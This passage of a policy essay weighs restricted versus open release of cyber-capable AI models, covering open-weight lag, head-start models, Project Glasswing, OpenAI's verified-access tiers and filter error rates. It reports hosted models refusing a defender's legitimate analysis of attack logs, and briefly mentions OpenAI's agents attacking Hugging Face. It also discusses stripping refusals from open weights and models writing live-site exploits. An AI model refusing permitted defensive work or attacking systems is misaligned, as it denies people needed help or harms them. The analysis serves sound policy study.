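Now suppose that every group, including the opportunists, finds a substitute after four months on average, so that λ is 3. After a year, restriction withholds only about 0.05q from each group, so even a large error in the developer's estimate of the harm opportunists do would affect only a twentieth of the ability. The earlier months matter more, because restriction still withholds 78 percent of q after one month, 47 percent after three and 22 percent after six.

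In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It measured the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025 it had put the average at three months.

The lag in cyber abilities seems to be longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven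 months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

The lag also varies between models, which an average doesn't show. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind.

These lags shouldn't go straight into the formula, because it needs the rate at which people find substitutes, and a lag is only the time between two release dates. If a comparable open-weight model always appeared exactly four months later, and nobody had another route, restriction would withhold the whole ability for four months and nothing afterwards. The constant rate would instead put the share withheld at 47 percent after three months, when it would really be 100 percent, and at 22 percent after six months, when it would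 really be zero. A developer planning a three-month delay would therefore underestimate its effect by using the constant rate.

An open-weight release also reaches everyone on the same day, whereas Commey's groups find their substitutes independently. Some people who can download a model can't run it. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for it. A state agency can afford these more easily than a small hospital supplier can.

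The similar model may also lack the one ability that made the original dangerous. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, and CAISI (2026) reported that the model beat GLM-5.2. But in 41 attempts on known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never wrote an exploit that let the attacker run any code they liked, while the most capable models managed this 20 times on average. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, though the simulated network had no defenders. AISI had already warned that its figures didn't predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jumps in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

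Other tests show almost no lag. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test by the Israeli company A Security in which two open-weight models matched or beat five commercial models at finding flaws planted in web applications. The test included no Anthropic models. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that in simulated break-ins run by the evaluation company Vals, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 percent of its objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73 percent. The gap was larger in the harder scenario, where the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21. So an attacker targeting a simple website may already have a substitute for the restricted model, while one who needs a new exploit for a modern browser may have to wait.

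Much less is known about how long defenders wait. Commey describes Hugging Face's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Its staff asked hosted commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then did the work on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The safeguards on the hosted models therefore delayed a defender. This is only one incident, and nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse defenders' requests or how long it takes to get an exception.

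The substitution argument is partly circular, like the marginal risk argument, because each open-weight release helps to justify the next. A single company may have to treat λ as fixed, but several companies or governments acting together could lower it.

### A head start for defenders

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A developer can use that time by giving a model to selected defenders before releasing it to the public, as Anthropic did with the early partners in Project Glasswing. The head start helps to the extent that defenders secure their systems before the public release and before attackers get a substitute.

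In Commey's model, selected defenders put protection in place at a rate μ (mu), so they take 1/μ years on average. The head start lasts τ (tau) years. In any short interval of length dt, a defender has a chance of μe^(−μt) dt of finishing. The chance that the attackers still have nothing at that moment is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up every moment from zero to τ gives the chance of success:

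μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction at the front is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the head start ends.

If defenders need three months on average, so μ is 4, and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, a three-month head start works about 57 percent of the time and a six-month one about 74 percent. The table also covers slower defenders and faster attackers.

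| Defenders' average time to protect | Attackers' average wait for a substitute | Three-month head start | Six-month head start | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 months | 57% | 74% | 81% |
| 3 months | 4 months | 47% | 55% | 57% |
| 6 months | 4 months | 29% | 37% | 40% |
| 2 years | 4 months | 8% | 12% | 14% |

When attackers need only four months on average, doubling the head start from three months to six adds at most eight percentage points. Getting defenders to finish in three months instead of six adds 18 percentage points without delaying public release. A developer might therefore achieve more by paying people to write and test patches than by keeping the model private longer.

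The formula is too strict in one respect, because a hospital that installs a patch a week after the attackers get their substitute loses the race but is exposed for only a week. It is too generous in others, because it describes one typical defender, assumes that the protection works, and leaves out the possibility that a selected defender leaks the AI model. Commey's model accounts separately for how many defenders take part, because a head start that goes perfectly for 50 large companies may do nothing for a hospital whose supplier isn't among them.

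### What happens when the assumptions change

Commey's full model compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. It includes benefits such as privacy and competition, harm from opportunists, and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. In the model, harm rises more than proportionally with the attackers' lead over the defenders.

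With the baseline numbers, the head start scores highest at −1.067 (in arbitrary units), just ahead of open weights with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights score −1.955. The best head start lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading that as a recommendation because the model allowed at most two years.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, the head start in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on which combinations Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access came out best in only 7.7 percent of combinations with a narrower range of inputs, and in 32.3 percent with a wider one.

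Although the paper's title is about delay, how fast adversaries find substitutes matters less in these results than how much harm opportunists do and how much everyone else benefits from the model. Controlled access came out ahead in 25.3 percent of the combinations of inputs with the slowest adversaries and 12.9 percent of those with the fastest. It came out ahead in 2.5 percent of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent of those with the most. The assumed benefits of wider access also had a large effect.

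This makes the treatment of opportunists especially important. In the baseline, safeguards on open weights prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the defenders' benefit by only 13 percent, even though a sophisticated adversary can remove them. Such safeguards could deter a bored teenager who doesn't know how to retrain a model. But if one skilled person removes the refusals and publishes the altered copy, the teenager can download that instead. If this happens within days, 62 percent is probably much too high, and open weights with safeguards would resemble minimally restricted weights, which are rarely the best option.

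Commey acknowledges other limits of the model. Its attackers and defenders don't learn from each other, and a substitute is either adequate or useless. A single event, such as a theft that puts the weights online for everyone, can't speed up every group at once. The policies also rank in the same order by benefit in every combination, with open weights always above controlled access, so someone who doubts that order will learn little from how often each policy won.

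### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the head start in more detail as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a decision and followers then respond as well as they can. The leader is an AI lab, which decides how many weeks a defender will have the new model before an attacker gets it. Zero weeks means a public release. The lab can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model.

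The defender and the attacker then race over one to three software flaws for 48 rounds, each representing a week. In each round, each side can attempt one step on one flaw, and for most steps the chance of success depends on the AI model that side is using. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Customers then install the patch gradually over nine weeks, a period taken from industry figures. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also compare it with the old software to see what it repairs, and build an exploit from that. Each use of a working exploit does damage in proportion to the share of customers who haven't installed the patch.

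The researchers work backwards from the last week to find each side's best strategy. They then look for the head start that gives the lab the best result, measured as the defender's welfare minus a fixed penalty for each week of delay.

Nobody can directly observe the chance that a model completes one of these steps in a week, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 estimate it from benchmark results. GPT-5.1 played all five members of an expert panel, including a malware specialist, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. For Mythos Preview, the panel's average estimates were 31 percent for finding a flaw, 26 percent for writing an exploit, 31 percent for writing a patch and 37 percent for testing one.

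These estimates can be converted to average times, since a step with a 25 percent chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview and there is a single flaw, the attacker needs about 7 weeks to get a working exploit and the defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. An attacker who still has Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks. Withholding Mythos Preview from the attacker therefore lets the average defender ship first, although customers still have to install the patch.

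The paper's main finding is that the defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker but gains very little when both get the same improvement. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare hardly changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. When only the defender had Mythos Preview, its welfare improved to −9.47.

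Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender having more steps to complete, but that explanation seems incomplete. By the same arithmetic, a defender with GPT-4o would ship a patch after about 35 weeks, while an attacker with GPT-4o would need about 39 weeks to write an exploit. The attacker finishes first only with later models, partly because the panel thought these had improved more at writing exploits than at writing and testing patches. If the next model were unusually good at testing patches, releasing it to both sides could help the defender.

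For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. Because these two reasonable versions of the model differ by a factor of two, neither is a good guide to how long a real head start should last. The researchers claim to identify a strategy rather than a precise duration.

They are more confident that some head start is best. They repeated the calculation 150 times for each of four steps between models, varying the estimates according to how much the panel disagreed. A head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of the cases. But five copies of GPT-5.1 probably share many mistakes, so their disagreement likely understates how uncertain the estimates are.

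The game also assumes that the attacker can't get an equally good model during the head start. Commey's λ, the rate at which attackers find substitutes, accounts for that possibility. At Commey's baseline rate, the chance that an attacker goes 168 days without finding a substitute is about 65 percent. If finding one takes four months on average, the chance is about 25 percent. A lab that relied on the game alone could keep its model private for months after attackers had caught up.

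The game includes neither opportunists nor outsiders. It treats all defenders as one party that gets the model on the first day, so it can't represent a defender without access, such as a hospital supplier that wasn't invited. Commey includes both groups but reduces the whole patching process to a single rate, μ. The two models together cover more than either does alone, but nobody has yet measured most of their inputs.

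### What carries over from older debates about disclosure

People argued about whether publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers or defenders long before these models existed. Commey takes two of the main quantities from a 2020 paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on publishing AI research. Shevlane and Dafoe considered whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, which became λ, and whether defenders could absorb it and deploy a fix, which became μ.

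The idea of a head start comes from software security. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after a deadline. In 2008 Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu worked out the best deadline mathematically. Immediate publication exposes customers before a patch exists, while permanent secrecy gives the maker little reason to write one. The best deadline therefore lies in between, and 90 days became the industry norm.

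According to Landolt and colleagues, this system works if attackers don't already know about the flaw, if the maker can patch it before somebody else finds it, and if customers install the patch before attackers work out what it repaired. AI makes all three conditions less likely. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that an open-weight model turned published security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update.

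The comparison with software disclosure is limited because a disclosure deadline concerns one flaw, and the danger mostly ends when everyone has installed the patch. People can keep using a published model to find flaws in other programs, including ones not yet written. Early access can still help defenders fix existing flaws, and afterwards they can use the model to check new code before shipping it. In the long run this may favour the defence, since a program's maker can always examine it before an attacker sees it, but only if makers do so and hospitals replace the old versions.

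People who have watched this year's attacks disagree about whether attackers or defenders are winning. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who studies AI risk, replies there that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They could both be right, since in terms of the two models, Delangue is claiming that one defender's work protects many others, and Papadatos that μ is low.

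Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after an October wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people had named "Black October". He took reports of strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs. The number of disclosed flaws was still rising steeply, and he expected it to take a long time to level off. A rising count is hard to interpret because it includes both flaws that defenders find and flaws that attackers have already used.

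The argument for a head start is much weaker in biology, where protection may take years. The last row of the table of head starts shows a similar case, in which defenders need two years and rarely finish before attackers who find a substitute model after four months. The need for materials and laboratory skill may still hold attackers back, but a developer that wants to publish the weights of a strong biology model can't rely on defenders finishing first.

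## Choosing who gets access, and in what order

A developer that gives defenders a head start has to decide who counts as a defender. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced different approaches a week apart. Anthropic picked organisations whose software huge numbers of people depend on, while OpenAI let anyone apply to be vetted.

These are two of several options between keeping a model inside the company and publishing its weights.

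| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can see and stop | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's own staff | Everything, unless someone steals the weights | Outsiders get no direct help |
| Findings only | The developer runs the model and gives customers the results | Every run | Customers can't direct the work themselves |
| Named partners | Organisations the developer picks | Most requests, and it can close an account | Everyone else waits |
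| Trusted access | Anyone who passes the checks | Most requests, and it can close an account | Paperwork, identity checks and less privacy |
| General hosted access | Any customer | Requests, but often not who sent them or why | Filters block some honest work |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Almost nothing | The cost of running the model, and exposure to everyone else who has it |

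A developer can use several of these options at once. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was using all of them, except open weights, for closely related models.

### GPT-2 and release by size

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam.

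In 2019, OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. In the meantime, it gave the larger versions to outside researchers who studied misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes a survey in which people rated the credibility of articles the models had written. The 355-million version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last release increased credibility much less than the one before it.

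Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of making it hard for other researchers to check its work. They also doubted that withholding the model would achieve anything. In August, more than two months before OpenAI released its model, two recent graduates of Brown University published one of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 of computing time.

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the model was never very dangerous, or that nobody could recognise the spam it wrote. The critics were probably right about GPT-2 itself, but the nine-month delay did little harm, since few people urgently needed the model.

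Later developers still released models in stages and gave outside researchers early access. But they mostly stopped publishing the weights of progressively larger models as the stages, because each publication was irreversible. In 2020 OpenAI instead offered GPT-3 through an API, partly because this made it easier to respond to misuse. Developers could then stage a release by giving successive groups of users access to the same model.

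### Who was in Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme on April 7, explains why Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to developers who cared less about safety. Anthropic wanted defenders to use the model first. The company planned to develop better filters on a less dangerous model and eventually offer models of this class to everyone.

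Reports differ on the number of partners because they count different groups. Anthropic named 11 launch partners besides itself, so some reports, including one from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, give 12. Anthropic also gave access to "over 40" more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Adding those to the 11 gives the figure of about 50.

Project Glasswing grew to roughly 200 organisations on June 2. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity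 agency, were among those given access.

In the June announcement, Anthropic said that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no one else had either. Within about a week, it launched Fable 5, the public version of its next model. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), the company deliberately made the filters conservative, so they blocked some legitimate security work. This may explain the apparent reversal, since Anthropic had said it needed safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it seems to have gone ahead with ones that were strong but imprecise.

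Access widened again on August 21, when the company put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code. According to SecurityWeek, customers get descriptions of the flaws and suggested fixes but can't use the model directly. This findings-only option suits the small hospital supplier quite well, since it wants a repaired program and doesn't need to write exploits. Limiting such a product to honest users is harder when the code is open-source, because anyone can get a copy.

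On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security staff looser filters on its weaker models. The merged programme has three tiers, and security teams and individuals can apply.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 22, 2026, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within about a month. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

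By October the total was much higher. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that there had been over 9,300 patches and that only 33 organisations had supplied data. Dividing patches by flaws gives about 7 percent, but this is only a rough guide because one patch can repair several flaws and, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the organisations sorted their findings in different ways.

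The record is easier to follow for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The share fixed depends on which flaws one counts.

| What is counted | Flaws | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers by May 22 | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All flaws reported to maintainers by May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| All flaws reported to maintainers by November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
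| All possible flaws found by November 2, counting only fixes marked in the public ledger | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

The third row comes from the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports. The fourth comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck, which counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The headline of Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, is based on that count. In the ledger, Anthropic reveals the details of a flaw only after a disclosure period ends, which may be why the ledger shows fewer fixes than the dashboard.

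The fourth row is too harsh a measure of patching, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. But the third row leaves out tens of thousands of possible flaws that nobody has checked yet. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled between May and November, but only to about one in eight.

The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and objects that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing any details. If he is right about the other models, there was less reason to restrict Mythos and less benefit in being a partner.

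The ledger partly answers his complaint about trust. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a "hash", a string of characters calculated from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves that the company had written down the flaw by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw matters.

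Outside firms reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94.2 percent as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws the maintainer won't fix. The results were much worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers decided 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine. Those reports came from a scanning service that Anthropic launched in October, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers. One project is a small sample, but it suggests that review by outside firms contributed a lot to the higher confirmation rate.

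Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to report flaws more slowly, because they couldn't write patches fast enough. Companies fixing their own code were much faster. Claude Security customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the fact that they didn't have to go through volunteers. A developer that wants to use its head start to get flaws fixed should therefore favour recipients who can change the code themselves. Where those recipients are unpaid maintainers, money and reviewers may help them more than a better model would. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. SecurityWeek notes that the fund consists of Claude credits, which maintainers can't use as income.

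### OpenAI's verified defenders

OpenAI started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In its announcement, the company argued that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, so defenders should get good tools early.

A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI expanded its pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it isn't practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wanted to base access on identity checks and other objective evidence, and to automate the process over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

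The contrast with Anthropic was smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI also had to choose who got its most permissive model. The thousands of verified users got existing models with looser filters. GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work, went to the highest tiers, starting with a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. In April, a defender who could verify their identity could get access from OpenAI that Anthropic didn't yet offer, but not necessarily to the most permissive model.

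OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. A user asks for a working exploit to check that a fix worked. By default, GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether the installed version is affected. For a verified user, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. The user then asks to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses even for verified users, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tries it on the test server.

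Attacking a live website is a routine security test if the user owns the site and a crime if not, but the request is worded the same way in both cases. OpenAI therefore limits GPT-5.5-Cyber to specialised users and checks more strictly who they are and what they have permission to test. This first version differs from GPT-5.5 mainly in that it refuses less, and OpenAI didn't intend it to be much more capable.

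OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It gave selected organisations access first and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. OpenAI could therefore sell Astra for writing, science and ordinary programming without waiting until it was safe to sell the cyber abilities.

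The weakness of this design is that the public model still contains the reserved ability, so anyone who gets past the filters has what the testers have. In April, a stranger who wanted to use Mythos Preview first needed an account at one of the partners. Astra's release was better for the millions of customers with no interest in hacking, but it depended much more on the filters working.

### Biology and GPT-Rosalind

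OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research, only to organisations it has approved. The method is the same as in cybersecurity, but several considerations differ.

An approved laboratory is easier to identify than a software defender. Work with dangerous pathogens usually takes place in universities and companies that have buildings, licences and safety committees, whereas an important piece of open-source software may depend on one person working at home. Restricting a biology model to institutions therefore shuts out fewer people who need it than the same restriction on a cybersecurity model would. It could still shut out a skilled laboratory in a poor country if the laboratory lacks the documents an American company expects.

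Leaks are more dangerous in biology than in software, because protecting people takes much longer than patching a program. For the same reason, giving approved biologists a head start does little to protect everyone else, unless some of them use it to develop treatments or better screening of DNA orders. The main reason to restrict GPT-Rosalind is to keep dangerous help from people outside approved laboratories, and that reason has no natural end date.

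### Who passes the checks

For the June expansion, Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. That makes sense for a programme with about 200 places, because a flaw in Windows matters more than one in a clinic's booking system. But it leaves a small company that sells software to hospitals near the back of the queue, and a gang looking for an easy target may prefer that company's program because only its customers use it. Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

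The October programme is much more open. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the tiers.

- Defense Access covers tasks such as studying malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a paid plan and a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's systems and the writing of exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but in a version of the page from early December Anthropic said high demand was making reviews slower.
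- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, for up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government, and former Glasswing members moved into this tier automatically.

An open-source maintainer who in May would have had to lobby for a place can now apply from home. But an independent researcher who writes exploits to show that flaws are serious can't get Red Team Access at all, however good their record. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two people with recognised certificates and can show a recent report or reference. These requirements are sensible signs of honesty, but they also favour firms that have money and work in countries where such certificates are common.

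Price is another obstacle. After their free credits ran out, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that Mythos Preview read and $125 per million that it wrote. A scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750, an expense that would matter to a volunteer but not to a bank.

The US government's role in the top tier is awkward for other countries. A European grid operator may not mind, but an operator in a country on bad terms with the US effectively needs a rival government's permission to test its own power stations with the best tools. Anthropic may see this as the purpose of the review, but the requirement also gives those countries a strong reason to prefer a Chinese open-weight model.

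Both companies also ask recipients to protect their accounts. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to log in with more than a password. They must also replace API keys, the codes that let a program use the model, at least every seven days, so that a stolen key works for a week at most. The company planned to ban long-lived keys in this tier and require phishing-resistant logins from December 15. These rules exclude some small organisations with poor security, but an organisation that can't protect its accounts is also a likely source of leaks.

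### Honest work that gets blocked

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its public models "block most cyber work". Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that people can still use these models to review code, look for flaws in their own source code and patch known problems.

The filters catch so many honest users because malicious requests are rare. Suppose one in a thousand security requests is malicious, and a filter blocks 95 percent of malicious requests and 5 percent of honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones. About 98 percent of the blocked requests are honest, even though the filter is rarely wrong about an honest request. Identity checks give the provider a group with fewer attackers, for whom it can reasonably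 loosen the filter, but they don't make the filter more accurate.

Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation, to test how its access tiers affect attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges. Without special access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat reports a 67.6 percent success rate with no safeguards, practically the same as the 68 percent under Red Team Access.

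On these tasks the filters gave no protection against a Red Team user, so security depended on whether Anthropic had approved the right people and would notice misuse afterwards. The test measures only how well the filters stop attacks. To measure how much legitimate work they block, the company would need to run a large sample of real defenders' requests through each tier and have security experts mark the mistakes. Anthropic warns approved users that the filters may still block some permitted work.

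### Leaks and commercial favours

The chance of a leak rises with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 39 percent with 50 organisations and about 87 percent with 200. Nobody knows the true rate, but a developer with 200 partners should plan for a leak.

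The harm from a leak depends on what gets out. Partners use Mythos on hosted services and never receive the weights, so Anthropic can close a stolen account. An employee could still copy exploits the model has written, or a partner's list of unpatched flaws. Such a list may be more useful to a thief than an hour with the model, because the model has already found the flaws. A programme that finds flaws much faster than anyone repairs them builds up a dangerous stockpile, which is another reason to put patching first.

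Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data so that it can notice misuse. OpenAI warns that it may limit its permissive models for customers who want no data stored or who use the models through another company's platform. This is a problem for a supplier whose contracts with hospitals forbid sharing code or records. Anthropic has been preparing a system that lets eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control, but a small supplier may not qualify.

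Early access also gives partners a commercial advantage. Glasswing launch partners CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a competitor without Mythos couldn't tell its customers that the strongest model had checked its software. Axios called the two AI companies "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic promised the first participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, which also gets them used to a product they will later pay for.

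Anthropic may still have chosen well. Security companies protect many customers, so excluding them to be fair to their rivals would have left those customers less safe. But Anthropic decided in private who would get valuable access, and it had commercial relationships with some of the companies it chose. It could have reduced suspicion by publishing its criteria at the start and having someone with no commercial interest in the outcome apply them. The April announcement did suggest that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such projects.

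The October rules still favour established firms in one respect. A security company can apply to use Claude on its customers' behalf if its own staff run the model and review the results, but nobody may yet sell a product that lets customers instruct the model themselves. The hospital supplier can hire an approved firm to check its program, but it has to pay what the approved firms charge.

### The case for open weights

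Supporters of open weights answer all these complaints by arguing that if anyone can download the model, nobody has to lobby for access, prove their identity or send confidential code to an American company.

Honest users also benefit from open weights because no one can withdraw them. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A hospital that builds its defences around a hosted model could lose access because of a mistaken suspicion, a policy change or a dispute between governments, but it could keep using an open-weight model on its own machines. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company turned to an open-weight model because the hosted ones refused requests to analyse the evidence.

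Open weights also help safety research, because outsiders can examine a model's internal workings and test its developer's claims. In its 2024 report on open models, NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act, but not restrict the publication of weights at that time. The strongest models of 2024 were far worse at finding flaws than Mythos, so the recommendation is less persuasive now.

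The developers' main reply is that publishing the weights gives thieves the same permanent access as hospitals. Anthropic also defends its restrictions as temporary. In June it expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and it wanted defenders to use the time before then. On this view, publishing the weights in April would have left defenders with no head start.

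This reply gets weaker as open-weight models catch up. Once a comparable open-weight model exists, a developer can loosen its filters without adding much risk, at least in cybersecurity. In biology, no later restriction could make up for the first publication of a really dangerous model, so the possibility that others may soon publish one is a poor excuse for a company to go first.

Hosted access could meet some of the other complaints. Findings-only products reach people who would never pass a Red Team review, and a provider can subsidise maintainers or promise long notice before it withdraws a model. But hosted access can't give the hospital complete privacy or independence from the provider. People who care most about privacy and independence will still want open weights even if trusted access works perfectly, and I don't think any of the developers' replies should persuade them that they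 would give up nothing by using hosted access instead.

### Questions for a release committee

The people who approve a release should be able to answer these questions in writing before it happens:

1. Which users need the dangerous ability itself, and which need only its results?
2. Can the first recipients repair the flaws they find, and who will pay for the repairs that fall to volunteers?
3. How could a hospital supplier with five employees, an independent researcher or a laboratory in a poor country get help, and by what date?
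4. What share of honest requests do the filters block in each tier, measured on work that real defenders do?
5. What could a dishonest employee of a recipient take away, and how long would it take us to notice?
6. Which recipients are our customers or investors, which of their competitors did we turn down, and who outside the sales team approved the list?
7. Who hears an appeal from someone we refuse or cut off?
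8. When do we expect a comparable model to be available for download, and what will we change when it is?
9. If we publish the weights, what can people do with the model after they remove its refusals, and who will have to defend against that?
10. What evidence would make us widen access, and what evidence would make us narrow it?

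## Who makes the decision

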